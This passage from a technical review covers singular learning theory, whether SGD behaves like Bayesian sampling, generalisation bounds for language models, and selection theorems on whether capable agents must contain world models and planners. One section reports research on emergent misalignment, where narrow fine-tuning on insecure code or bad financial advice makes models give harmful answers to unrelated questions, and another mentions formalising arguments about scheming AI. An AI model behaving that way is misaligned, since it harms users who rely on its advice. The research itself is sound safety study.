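This function passes through (1, 1) for every value of w. Near w = 0 it is almost x⁴, and its squared distance from x⁴ grows as w⁴, so λ is 1/4. Near w = 1 it is almost the constant 1, and the squared distance grows as (w − 1)², so λ is 1/2. The more complicated function, x⁴, therefore has the lower λ. A low λ implies a simple function only if the parameter-function map links low λ to simplicity.

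Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied that λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct setting of a given model's weights, and that this differs from the complexity of the function itself. He separated two puzzles. The first is how overparameterised models can generalise at all. He thinks the theory comes close to resolving this, apart from questions such as how SGD relates to the posterior. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He agreed that the theory does not explain this, but he thinks it reduces the puzzle to explaining why such networks reach a low loss with a low λ and a low singular fluctuation, a related quantity.

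Skalse accepted that this reduction was a real step, but thought that studying the parameter-function map would give an answer sooner. That seems right for the second puzzle, because measurements of P(f) are about actual networks, whereas the general theorems also apply to the one-weight model. Both men expected the theory to be more useful for understanding sudden changes during training.

### Does SGD follow the posterior over weights?

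The theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but applying it to SGD requires a further argument. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) relies on approximating SGD as Langevin dynamics, which assumes more regular gradient noise than real networks produce.

Scherlis and Belrose show that, even in a quadratic bowl, gradient descent narrows the spread of the weights in steep directions far more than the posterior does. They find it more plausible that training ends up in each separate low-loss region with probability proportional to the region's volume. That would be enough for the sampling account if all the networks in a region computed essentially the same function.

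Separate regions can also be hard to reach. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SGD passed through several polygon solutions, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. But they never saw it move from the pentagon to the hexagon, which is the main switch in the posterior. They suggest that such regions may be far apart or separated by high-loss weights. Many of these runs began near a chosen solution, so they do not show how often SGD would reach each polygon from ordinary random weights.

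*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes how noise could move the weights towards a lower λ after the loss has reached zero. For example, the loss x₁⁴x₂² is zero on both axes. On the x₁-axis, λ is 1/2 (except at the origin), because the loss rises quadratically away from the axis. On the x₂-axis, it rises as a fourth power, and λ is 1/4. If the weights start on the x₁-axis, noise keeps pushing them slightly off it, to places where the loss also slopes down towards the x₂-axis. On average, this produces a drift of −2/x₁ along the x₁-axis, which becomes stronger as x₁ approaches zero. The weights reach the x₂-axis and then stay on it.

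Larsson derives a similar picture for general smooth losses, in which the weights move to regions of lower and lower λ until they reach the lowest one they can get to from their starting point without leaving the zero-loss set. The result therefore depends on where training begins, whereas the posterior does not. The analysis assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and excludes ReLU networks, and Larsson has not proved that the dynamics converge to the limit he describes.

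Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that SGD's solutions on the "moons" data tended to have low coefficients. They also tested their diffusion model on several language and image networks. The networks' weights drifted more slowly than they would in ordinary random motion, as the model predicts. But they compared SGD with the posterior only on the "moons" data.

For a more direct test, Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating P_SGD(f|S) from the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour. One could then compare this estimate with the volume around the trained solution.

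## Does the account reach large models and unfamiliar inputs?

The comparisons of SGD with random sampling used small classifiers that trained until they made no errors. Large language models instead learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a long stream of text, most of which they usually see only once. They never fit the text exactly, because nobody can predict every next word.

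### Training that never reaches zero error

Guess-and-check would never finish on such data, since no setting of the weights predicts every token with certainty. The account therefore needs the posterior of singular learning theory, which weights each setting by its loss instead of accepting or rejecting it. For D training tokens and an average loss per token of L(w), where the loss on a token is −ln of the probability that the model gave it, this posterior is proportional to

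p(w) e^(−D·L(w)).

The earlier posterior is the special case in which the loss is either zero or infinite. For two functions A and B, with prior probabilities P(A) and P(B), the new posterior gives

P(A|S) / P(B|S) = (P(A) / P(B)) · e^(D(L_B − L_A)).

Suppose there are a billion training tokens and A's loss is lower by 0.01. B then needs a prior probability e^10,000,000 times as large as A's to be equally likely under the posterior. That ratio is about 14 million bits. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight would have 50 million weights, so a difference of less than a third of a bit per weight is enough. Volume can therefore still matter at this scale, even though the surviving functions no longer all have the same likelihood.

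When a model trains in a single pass, each batch is new to it, so the loss on that batch before the update is already a test loss. The model cannot do well on this loss by memorising, so the harder question is why the loss on new text falls as fast as it does.

It is impractical to train a large language model a million times to count the functions it finds, so the direct evidence comes from simpler problems. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with a posterior over two predictors for regression problems, one that has memorised the training tasks and one that also handles new ones. The posterior weighs each predictor's loss against its complexity, measured by the compressed size of its code. In some conditions with few training tasks, the posterior failed to predict the transformers' bias towards memorising,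 because the code for both predictors compressed to about the same size. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also models training as a trade-off between loss and complexity, but notes that no general result for deep learning establishes how the trade-off should develop or which measure of complexity to use.

### Bounds for language models

There is more evidence on whether trained language models are simple relative to their data. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on expected loss from the length of a model's description, much as PAC-Bayes bounds use ln(1/P(S)). The models they consider are trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. Older bounds treated whole documents as the independent examples, but these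 models have hundreds of times more weights than documents. Finzi and colleagues instead bound the expected loss on each token given the text before it, which doesn't require tokens to be independent.

For N weights rounded to b bits each, and a vocabulary of V tokens, they proved that with high probability

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss,

where C is about (N/D) · b ln 2, the description length per training token. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The term √(2C) pays for mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions, so that no token has a probability near zero. The table gives their example, with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, which makes C about 1/9.

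| Term | Size, in nats per token |
|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Rounding loss | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the bound is about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. This guarantee is real but loose, because the actual gap between training and test loss is extremely small. On Pythia, a family of open models, the bound improved with size. But with a fixed four bits per weight, the two largest terms did not shrink, and most of the improvement came from better training loss.

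Showing that C itself falls with scale requires a better code than rounding. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) provides one. A "student" model generates numbered batches of text from a known random seed, and a "teacher" model trained on real text picks one for the student to learn from. Anyone with the untrained student and the list of picks can rebuild the trained student. Each pick takes about KL(Q‖P) bits to record, where Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's, so the code is short if the two distributions stay close.

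For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, this code needs close to one bit per weight, and even less as models grow. In the example above, one bit per weight would cut the two largest terms from about 1.7 nats to 0.7. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, then worsened as the model memorised the tokens. The guarantee covers the student, but not a model trained directly on real text.

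Other approaches give much weaker results. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of features active inside a model, about ten thousand, instead of the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.8 bits per token, only slightly below the 15.6 bits of random guessing. With a smaller calibration sample, it rose to 20.1 bits.

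None of these bounds tests the sampling account directly, because the researchers chose the codes, and a model with a short code need not occupy a large share of weight space. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for a small Pythia model is almost 12 decimal digits per weight, or about 39 bits. At 20 tokens per weight, 39 bits would make C ln V nearly 15 nats, which is worse than guessing. Their estimate is probably much too high. But until someone has a better one, the short codes are evidence that trained language models are simple, but not that random weights are especially likely to produce them.

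Finzi and colleagues also say that their theory does not explain why the models are so compressible or why training loss falls with scale the way it does. A bound on the loss for single tokens does not guarantee good text when the model writes at length, because each new token then follows text that the model produced itself.

### A bound without a fixed source of data

These guarantees all cover new data from the same source as the training data. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derived a guarantee that also covers new kinds of input, such as indoor photographs for a classifier trained on outdoor ones.

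The learner in his bound averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. It receives an input x₁, states a probability for each possible label (0 or 1), learns the correct label y₁, updates the posterior and moves on to x₂. Its error on each input is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a coin toss costs one bit. By the chain rule of probability, its predictions multiply together to give the probability that the prior assigned to the whole sequence of labels. After m inputs, therefore,

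total error = −log₂ ∫ f(y₁|x₁, w) · … · f(y_m|x_m, w) p(w) dw,

where f(y|x, w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to label y on input x.

Now pick any reference network w*, and let W_ε be the set of weight settings whose log₂-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε on every possible input and label. Leaving all other settings out of the integral can only make it smaller. Each setting that remains gives the observed labels at least 2^(−εm) times the probability that w* gives them. Hence

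total error ≤ total error of w* + εm + C(w*, ε),

where C(w*, ε) = −log₂ P(W_ε) is the number of bits needed to locate the reference network in weight space to within the tolerance. (This C is a total in bits, unlike the C per token in the language-model bounds.) A smaller ε reduces the second term but increases the third.

The derivation assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so they may depend on one another or change in kind halfway through. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the same kind of bound for any weighted mixture of predictors and points out that the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

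In exchange, the volume can include only weight settings that agree with w* on all inputs. A setting that agrees with w* on outdoor photographs but not on indoor ones would mislabel the indoor ones when they arrived, so the proof cannot count it. The learning coefficient, by contrast, comes from a volume defined by average loss on the training distribution. Bushnaq therefore expects C(w*, ε) to be at least as large as the corresponding quantity based on that volume, and asks how much larger it is in practice. Leaving out inputs that can never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, may lower C(w*, ε).

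### Copying a string of bits

The bound limits only the total error, so it doesn't guarantee a correct output on any single unfamiliar input. Joar Skalse gives the example of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This function has a very short program on strings of bits, yet a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers, written in binary, does not reliably copy even ones. Every odd number ends in 1, so the training data fit "copy the last bit" and "always end with 1" equally well.

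We can calculate what happens in a single threshold unit that sees only the last bit x and outputs 1 if vx + b is greater than zero. Let v and b be independent standard Gaussians. The unit fits the odd numbers if v + b is positive, which has probability 1/2. It copies the last bit only if b is also negative, as it is in a quarter of the settings that fit. Guess-and-check therefore gets the last bit of even numbers wrong three times out of four. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting with v and b both at zero, raises them equally, so b ends up positive and the unit always gets that bit wrong.

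Bushnaq's bound still holds here. The settings that copy have a prior probability of 1/8, so locating them takes three bits. The averaging learner uses one bit on the first odd number and two on the first even number, and makes no errors after that. But someone has to give it the correct label for an even number. A network whose weights are fixed after training gets no such correction, so it can make the same mistake on every even number.

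The reference network may also do badly on the new inputs, and then the bound allows the learner to do badly too. The bound applies to an average over the posterior, whereas SGD returns one network. A comment on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* objects that the two are usually completely different algorithms. The experiments on digits that found them close tested only familiar kinds of input.

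### Would networks learn any short program?

A learner that gave more weight to shorter programs would copy even numbers correctly, since "return the input" is shorter than "return the input with its last bit set to 1". Bushnaq considers such a learner with limits on time and memory. It draws programs of a fixed length at random. A rule that needs only k bits has a prior probability of at least 2^(−k), because the remaining bits can take any value. The same derivation then shows that the learner's total error exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most the number of bits that program needs.

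He proposes two conjectures about how this learner compares with one that averages over networks:

- The program learner does almost as well as any reference network. Its extra error is at most C(w*, ε), plus the length of a program that simulates the architecture, plus a tolerance.
- The network learner does almost as well as any program within the limits. Its extra error is at most the program's length, plus the bits needed to locate a simulator of the computer in weight space, plus a tolerance.

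If both were true, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than changing the programming language. Bushnaq guesses that something like the first is true, because a computer with enough time can simulate any network. He thinks the second is false for architectures in general. His definition of a network includes families of polynomials, for example, and he doubts that random polynomials behave like random programs.

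The second conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate a computer, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for transformers and did not quite succeed. A short program has to leave the unused weights completely free, just as it leaves unused bits free. In the discussion of his post, he explains that a strongly negative bias can switch off a surplus ReLU unit, but the bias then has to stay negative and the unit's other weights have to stay small enough not to override it. In his attempts, these restrictions multiplied the effective length of a program by a factor greater than one.

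Fully connected networks have a more obvious problem with the identity function. They need separate weights to copy each bit, so the information needed to locate the function grows with the length of the string, even though the program stays short. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise consider it unsettled whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs. They see some encouraging evidence in networks that learned from the output of randomly generated programs and then predicted well on unseen inputs. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that part of this success must come from a bias the networks had before training.

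### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models offer a practical example of training data that fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. When researchers fine-tune a model on insecure code or risky financial advice, it often starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The rule "give bad financial advice" would fit the financial data, but the model behaves more as if it had learned "give bad advice".

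Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for training runs that learned the narrow rule. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and clearly better behaviour on unrelated questions. The largest such difference in behaviour was small and shrank as they evaluated more answers. In most of their experiments, lower training loss was associated with more harmful behaviour on unrelated questions.

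We would expect this if broad solutions occupied more of the nearby weight space, but it is weak evidence that they do. The search varied only the schedule, for one model and one data set, and all the runs may have ended in the same region. Fine-tuning also starts from a trained model instead of random weights, so the relevant prior is some distribution around that model, and we can't tell what it favours from the experiments with random weights. The model's state before fine-tuning does seem to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could use the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards.

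Some of the broad misalignment may occur because the model loses part of its earlier safety training, rather than because it learns a broad rule. The same researchers fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum and found that even the answers users had rated highest caused some misalignment, although the lowest-rated answers caused more. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but says it is an open question why the misalignment generalises so broadly.

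A more direct test would compare the volumes around a narrow solution and a broad one that have the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Researchers could try to produce the narrow solution by also training the model to answer unrelated questions normally. If the broad solution had the larger volume, the sampling account would explain why ordinary fine-tuning leads to it.

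## How could the account show that a trained agent has a particular structure?

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed so far to what it does next. Training selects policies by their behaviour, because the loss or reward depends only on what the system does. Behaviour alone may not show whether the system contains a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. If training were close to random sampling from the weights that do well, one could approach this question by comparing the volume of those weights that produce planning with the volume of those that do not.

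### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

A selection theorem shows that systems selected for some behaviour must have, or probably have, a particular internal structure. The selection process can be natural selection, market competition or the training of a network. The term comes from John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021). Wentworth wants such theorems to show what an agent's parts are, what passes between them, and how they relate to the low-level system that implements them.

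Wentworth's standard example is the family of coherence theorems. Roughly, a strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. The equivalence covers only the strategy's choices, so a long list of memorised choices could satisfy the theorem without containing utilities or probabilities. Wentworth also allows for theorems about "most" optimal systems or about "broad" optima, and the sampling account could help with these.

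In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth describes the theorem he would most like to see, for which Thomas Kwa had offered a $5,000 prize. He wants a proof that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states, then it very probably has a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, for example, the model grows. The search process takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each must be a module, meaning that it affects the rest of the system only through these inputs and outputs. Wentworth gives no credit for a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts.

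A commenter doubted that good agents need separate modules for modelling and planning, and described an agent without them. The agent starts with a rough plan, draws a batch of candidate world models, and scores each model by how well it fits the observations. It then adjusts the plan to work better in each model, in proportion to that model's score. After many rounds it should reach the same plan as an agent that first settles its beliefs and then plans, without ever storing a model of its overall beliefs. The commenter accepted that this generally takes more computation, and thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient version keeps modelling and planning apart. Such a proof would not be enough for an argument about volume, because random sampling favours mechanisms that leave many weights free, and favours fast ones only to the extent that the network has too few layers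 for slow ones.

### A framework with its definitions left open

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to state the problem mathematically. He looks inside a policy for a planner that proposes actions, a world model that predicts the result of each action, and some encoding of values that determines which result the agent prefers.

In Altair's set-up, a policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and the environment then changes state and produces the next observation. He runs every policy in some class in every environment in another class for a fixed number of steps, scores each policy on the resulting sequences of environment states, and discards those that score below a threshold. The environments have to be varied for a high score to show much about a policy's structure. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy could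 always reach the exit by keeping to the left-hand wall, without any planning.

Lookup tables would pass this filter, because a table that lists an action for every possible history of observations can match the behaviour of any successful policy. Altair therefore also discards policies above some description length. With ten possible observations at each step, a full table needs a row for each of the 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, whereas a planning program stays the same length however long the run is. The limit must be loose enough to admit at least one real agent.

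In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood (2025) calculated how short a lookup table can be. If all the inputs and outputs are different, a table that covers N tested inputs takes at least 2N log₂(2N) bits, even with an optimal code for the entries. About 500 correct answers are therefore enough to show that a program of 10,000 bits is not just a table. For a network with a billion 8-bit weights, it would take about 140 million. Altair mentions robustness as an alternative way to rule out tables, because a finite table eventually runs out of entries as the environments grow. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* develops this idea.

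The last requirement is a measure of agent structure, which is close to zero for a lookup table and highest for an ideal agent. Altair would like a formula that gives the minimum structure a policy must have, based on how long it ran, how long its description is, and how far its performance fell short of the ideal. Preferably, this minimum should approach the ideal agent's value as the run gets longer and the shortfall shrinks to zero.

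He says this is a framework and not yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined the measure of structure or several of the other objects. There may be a class of policies that approach ideal performance with no agent structure, and he would find a proof of that equally exciting. He is pursuing the framework partly to replace informal counting arguments about dangerous kinds of AI system, such as those that scheme, with formal ones.

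Altair's formula would apply to every policy that survives the filters. The sampling account suggests a weaker goal, in which some policies without the structure could survive as long as training is very unlikely to find them. The account also replaces the strict limit on length with a gradual one. A network may have room for a table that needs a billion weights at particular values, but random weights would almost never produce it.

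### Adding up the rivals

Let P be the distribution over policies that random weights give, G the set of policies that pass training, and A the set of policies with the structure in question. Under guess-and-check, the probability that the trained policy has the structure is

P(A|G) = 1 − P(G without A) / P(G).

To show that this is at least 1 − δ, one must show that

P(G without A) ≤ δ P(G).

A lower bound on P(G) is the easier one to find, because a single example is enough. If a known network has the structure and passes training, and specifying its weights to within a suitable tolerance takes 200 bits, then P(G) is at least 2^(−200). Bushnaq's error bound uses the same kind of quantity. It is harder to find the other bound needed, an upper bound on the total probability of all policies that pass training without the structure, including those nobody has thought of.

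Bounding each of these policies separately is not enough. Suppose that the structured policy has probability 2^(−200), and that its rivals are lookup tables with 1,000 one-bit entries, each with probability 2^(−1000). The structured policy is then 2^800 times as probable as any particular table. But if training checks only 100 of the entries, the other 900 can take any values, so 2^900 tables pass. Their total probability is

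2^900 × 2^(−1000) = 2^(−100),

which is 2^100 times that of the structured policy. Guess-and-check would almost certainly return a table. The chaotic tanh networks failed for the same reason.

Further checks change the balance quickly, because each one halves the number of tables that pass and doesn't affect the structured policy.

| Entries checked | Tables that pass | Their total probability | Chance of the structured policy |
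|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^900 | 2^(−100) | about 2^(−100) |
| 200 | 2^800 | 2^(−200) | 50% |
| 207 | 2^793 | 2^(−207) | 99.2% |
| 300 | 2^700 | 2^(−300) | all but about 2^(−100) |

The same reasoning works for rivals other than tables, provided that they all make mistakes. Suppose that every policy without the structure would fail at least a fraction ε of the tests, where a test might be a whole episode in a randomly chosen environment. Any one of them passes m independent tests with probability at most e^(−εm), so the expected total probability of those that pass is at most e^(−εm) too. If the structured policies that never fail have a total probability of at least p, then

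m ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η)) / ε

tests are enough to make P(A|G) at least 1 − δ, except with probability η over the choice of tests. With p = 2^(−200), ε = 10%, and δ and η both 1%, this comes to about 1,480 tests.

This is a kind of selection theorem, and it applies to any structure, not only to the parts of an agent. That partly answers a reviewer's objection to Wentworth's 2021 post that some powerful systems, such as language models before fine-tuning, don't fit the usual picture of an agent. But nearly all the difficulty is in the premise that every policy without the structure fails a fair share of the tests. Adding tests doesn't reduce the probability of a short heuristic that never fails. If the heuristic takes 150 bits to locate and a planner takes 200, the heuristic is 2^50 times as probable. The left-hand-wall rule is such a heuristic for mazes without loops, and the commenter's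 agent with tangled modelling and planning may be one for much harder tasks.

One can deal with a rival like this by finding tests that it fails, showing directly that it occupies little volume, or widening A to include it. Widening A makes the theorem easier to prove but less informative, since "has a world model" would then cover systems in which nobody could identify one. Lookup tables are easy to rule out, because they are long and fail as soon as training tests something they don't contain. The argument still lacks a reason to think that no simple set of heuristics does well in the training environments.

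### From random sampling to SGD

So far the sampler has been guess-and-check. The total variation distance between the SGD distribution and the posterior is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes:

TV = max over sets E of |P_SGD(E) − P_B(E)|.

It equals half the sum of the differences |P_SGD(f) − P_B(f)| over all outcomes f. If E is the set of policies without the structure, the definition gives

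P_SGD(E) ≤ P_B(E) + TV.

The probability of a single property can differ between two methods by the full distance between them. In the three-input threshold unit, the distance between guess-and-check and small-step SGD is 3/16. The chance that the unit outputs 0 whenever the third input is on rises from 1/12 under guess-and-check to 13/48 under SGD, an increase of 3/16.

So if random sampling missed the structure with probability 2^(−100), and the distance were 0.02, we could guarantee only that SGD finds the structure at least 98% of the time. A distance of this size is realistic even where the agreement is good. In the comparison on handwritten digits, 2.3% of SGD's runs ended at functions that no posterior draw produced, and with partly random labels about 76% did. A distance near 0.02 still lets the account explain why the average error is low, because a few odd runs hardly change an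 average, but it can't support near-certainty about structure, since the odd runs might be the ones without it.

A bound on the ratio between SGD's probability of finding a policy and random sampling's would be more useful. If this ratio never exceeded a million, a failure probability of 2^(−100) under random sampling would rise to at most about 2^(−80) under SGD. The bound has to hold for every policy without the structure, including those far too rare for any experiment to measure their frequency. The experiments on the digits therefore can't establish it, although most of the functions that both methods found there differed in probability by less than a factor of ten. A limit on the KL divergence was enough for the PAC-Bayes guarantee but is too weak here, because a training method could end every run in a set of policies with posterior probability 2^(−100) and still have a divergence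 of only about 69 nats from the posterior.

SGD might also systematically avoid some structures. In *Proof idea* (2025), Bushnaq describes SGD as an approximation to Bayesian learning that uses less compute, and cites parity as a problem that only the Bayesian learner can handle. Parity, like the product x₁x₂x₃, has no simpler part for SGD to learn first. Planning might be similar if a world model and a planner are each useless without the other. SGD would then find planners less often than their volume suggests, and would more often end at heuristics that it can build up one at a time. Whether planning has to be learned all at once is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between tasks.

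### From functions to mechanisms

Even if SGD and random sampling agreed perfectly on functions, that would not show which structure a trained agent has. Very different computations can produce the same policy (a rule from observations to actions), and P(f) adds up the volumes of all of them. Suppose that a function can be computed by a planner, with probability 2^(−300), or by a set of precomputed responses, with probability 2^(−290). The function may be far more probable than all its competitors, but only about one in a thousand of the weight settings that compute it would contain a planner.

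The set A therefore has to be a set of weight settings, and the sampler has to be a distribution over weights. This makes the sampling claim harder to support, because the experiments on digits compared lists of output labels, which don't show how a network arrived at them. The claim doesn't have to hold for each setting, though, since rescaling a ReLU network changes its weights without changing its mechanism in any interesting way. It would be enough for SGD to reach each region of weight space whose networks share a mechanism about as often as random sampling would.

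There is some theory of how the posterior treats different mechanisms. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study it for Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a finite table of instructions. They let the machine misread each entry in its table with some probability, which turns the separate programs into points in a continuous space. Each program that solves the task then has a local learning coefficient λ. Two programs with the same outputs have the same loss, so with n examples, and for large n, the odds between their neighbourhoods are roughly

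n^(λ₂ − λ₁) to 1

in favour of the program with coefficient λ₁. If the coefficients are 10 and 12, then 10,000 examples favour the lower one by about 10⁸ to 1, although no observation of the outputs could tell the two apart.

The coefficient λ depends on how errors in the instructions affect the output. In one of Murfet and Troiani's examples, a machine accepts strings containing the letter A. When it runs for two steps on short strings, the loss curves upwards in only 4 of the 30 directions in which its instructions can vary. They also show that a program that corrects its own errors as it runs has a smaller upper bound on λ. So the posterior tends to favour programs that keep working when their instructions are slightly damaged. This is the kind of preference among mechanisms that the structural argument needs, but it isn't obviously a preference for planning. Someone would have to show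 that planners tolerate such damage better than competing heuristics do. Murfet and Troiani also warn that terms smaller than λ ln n may matter a good deal for programs.

It would be simpler to compare mechanisms by program length, as the worked example did when it turned 200 bits into a probability of 2^(−200). Bushnaq tried to justify this for transformers and recurrent networks in a proof sketch. He set out six claims that, if all true, would make Bayesian learning on such networks equivalent to Solomonoff induction with limits on program length, running time and memory.

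A commenter objected to the last of them. When the hypotheses form a list, program length enters through the prior probability chosen for each program, which contributes a fixed amount however much data arrives. With continuous weights, the term λ ln n grows with the data and eventually matters more, so one has to show that λ itself depends on program length. The commenter knew of a partial link, which is that unused bits in a Turing machine's code lower its λ, so a short program has a limited λ. This helps with the easier half of the structural argument, because it implies that a short planner has a fair amount of volume around it. The harder half needs an upper limit on the volume of everything else, which an upper limit on λ doesn't provide.

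Other recent selection theorems don't count volumes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that agents with good average performance must have predictive internal structure. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) measures how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment, but makes no claim about the form of any internal model.

### Selecting for the ability to learn

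Vanessa Kosoy has sketched a theorem that avoids volumes and aims at a different conclusion, that selection in a complex environment produces agents that learn. Take an environment so irregular that no program can generate it. Suppose that some policy with a finite program nevertheless does as well there as any policy could, provided that rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones. If this were the only environment in which the policy did so well, then the phrase "the environment in which this policy is optimal" would define it with a finite amount of information. Kosoy takes that to be impossible for an environment of unlimited complexity. The policy must therefore be optimal in infinitely many environments, and in that sense it is a learning algorithm for all of them. (A finite definition is not quite the same thing as a program, so a rigorous version needs an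 environment that no finite definition picks out. All but countably many environments qualify.)

As a simple example, suppose an agent moves through an endless series of rooms, staying longer in each than in the one before. Each room has two levers, one of which gives a reward every time, and no program can generate the list of which lever works in which room. But a program can try a lever, switch if nothing happens, and then keep using the one that works. The reward lost by trying the wrong lever becomes a negligible fraction of the total as the stays get longer, so in the long run this policy does as well as one that had the list, and it would do so for any other list.

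The conclusion can also hold for a policy that learns nothing. Suppose that pulling the left lever always gives the most reward, and that the unpredictable part of the environment is a pattern on the wallpaper. The policy "always pull left" is then optimal in infinitely many environments, one for each pattern. To rule this out, the theorem would need to require that the unpredictable part affects which actions are best. Kosoy treats the argument as a starting point and lists further work, such as replacing the limit of long-run reward with a bound on how much reward the policy loses, and accounting for limited computing power. The sketch also assumes that the environment has no traps, or only traps that a finite description can cover, since an agent that learns by trial and error may not recover from its first mistake.

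Even when the agent has to learn, the argument concerns only its behaviour. In the rooms with two levers, an agent that holds beliefs about each lever and plans how to test them would pass, but so would one that follows the rule "switch when the lever gives no reward".

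## What has been proved or measured about structure in trained agents?

Several recent theorems make precise the idea that an agent that can reach many different goals in an environment must know something about how that environment works. They apply to every agent that performs well enough, so they need no assumption about SGD or volume in weight space. However, the structure they establish is much looser than a planner with separate parts. Other researchers have studied the training process, with results that bear more directly on whether training resembles random sampling.

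### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the door", or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Richens and colleagues proved that one can then calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

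|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and n is 201, the error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.07 for one that does only half as well as possible.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose it has to take action a in state s 100 times, and the probability P that s′ follows is 0.3 each time. If the agent starts with "left", it succeeds when s′ follows at most k times. If it starts with "right", it succeeds when s′ follows more than k times. For k = 20, "left" would succeed only about 2% of the time, so a competent agent starts with "right". For k = 40, "left" would succeed about 99% of the time, so it starts with "left". The value of k at which the agent switches therefore reveals P. Even an agent with δ = 0.5 can choose wrongly only when k is between 28 and 31, where the two chances of success are within a factor of two of each other.

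After the first move, the agent should keep returning to s and taking action a in both cases, so only the first moves carry information about P. A large enough table of goals, situations and actions would also pass the test, and the same procedure would recover a world model from it. Richens and colleagues therefore claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In terms of the volume argument, if A is the set of policies from which one can recover the environment's probabilities, every policy that passes belongs to A. P(A|G) is then 1 under any training method, so the theorem doesn't depend on facts about SGD.

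The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that if the agent has to reach each goal with its first action, even perfect performance gives no information about P. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly see. For random agents, δ has to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first move on the either-or goals succeeds half the time. That is at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices carry no information about P.

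Real agents are unlikely to satisfy the main assumption. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and all of them failed completely on some goals at every depth tested. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that if an agent is deterministic, has no memory and is less than optimal, then for any fixed δ below 1 it must break the assumption at some depth. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. For δ below 1/2, the error is at most

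(1/(1 − 2δ)) · ( 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ).

With P = 0.3, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the original. The new bound shrinks to zero as n grows only if δ does too. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can be used to check what an agent knows but not to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

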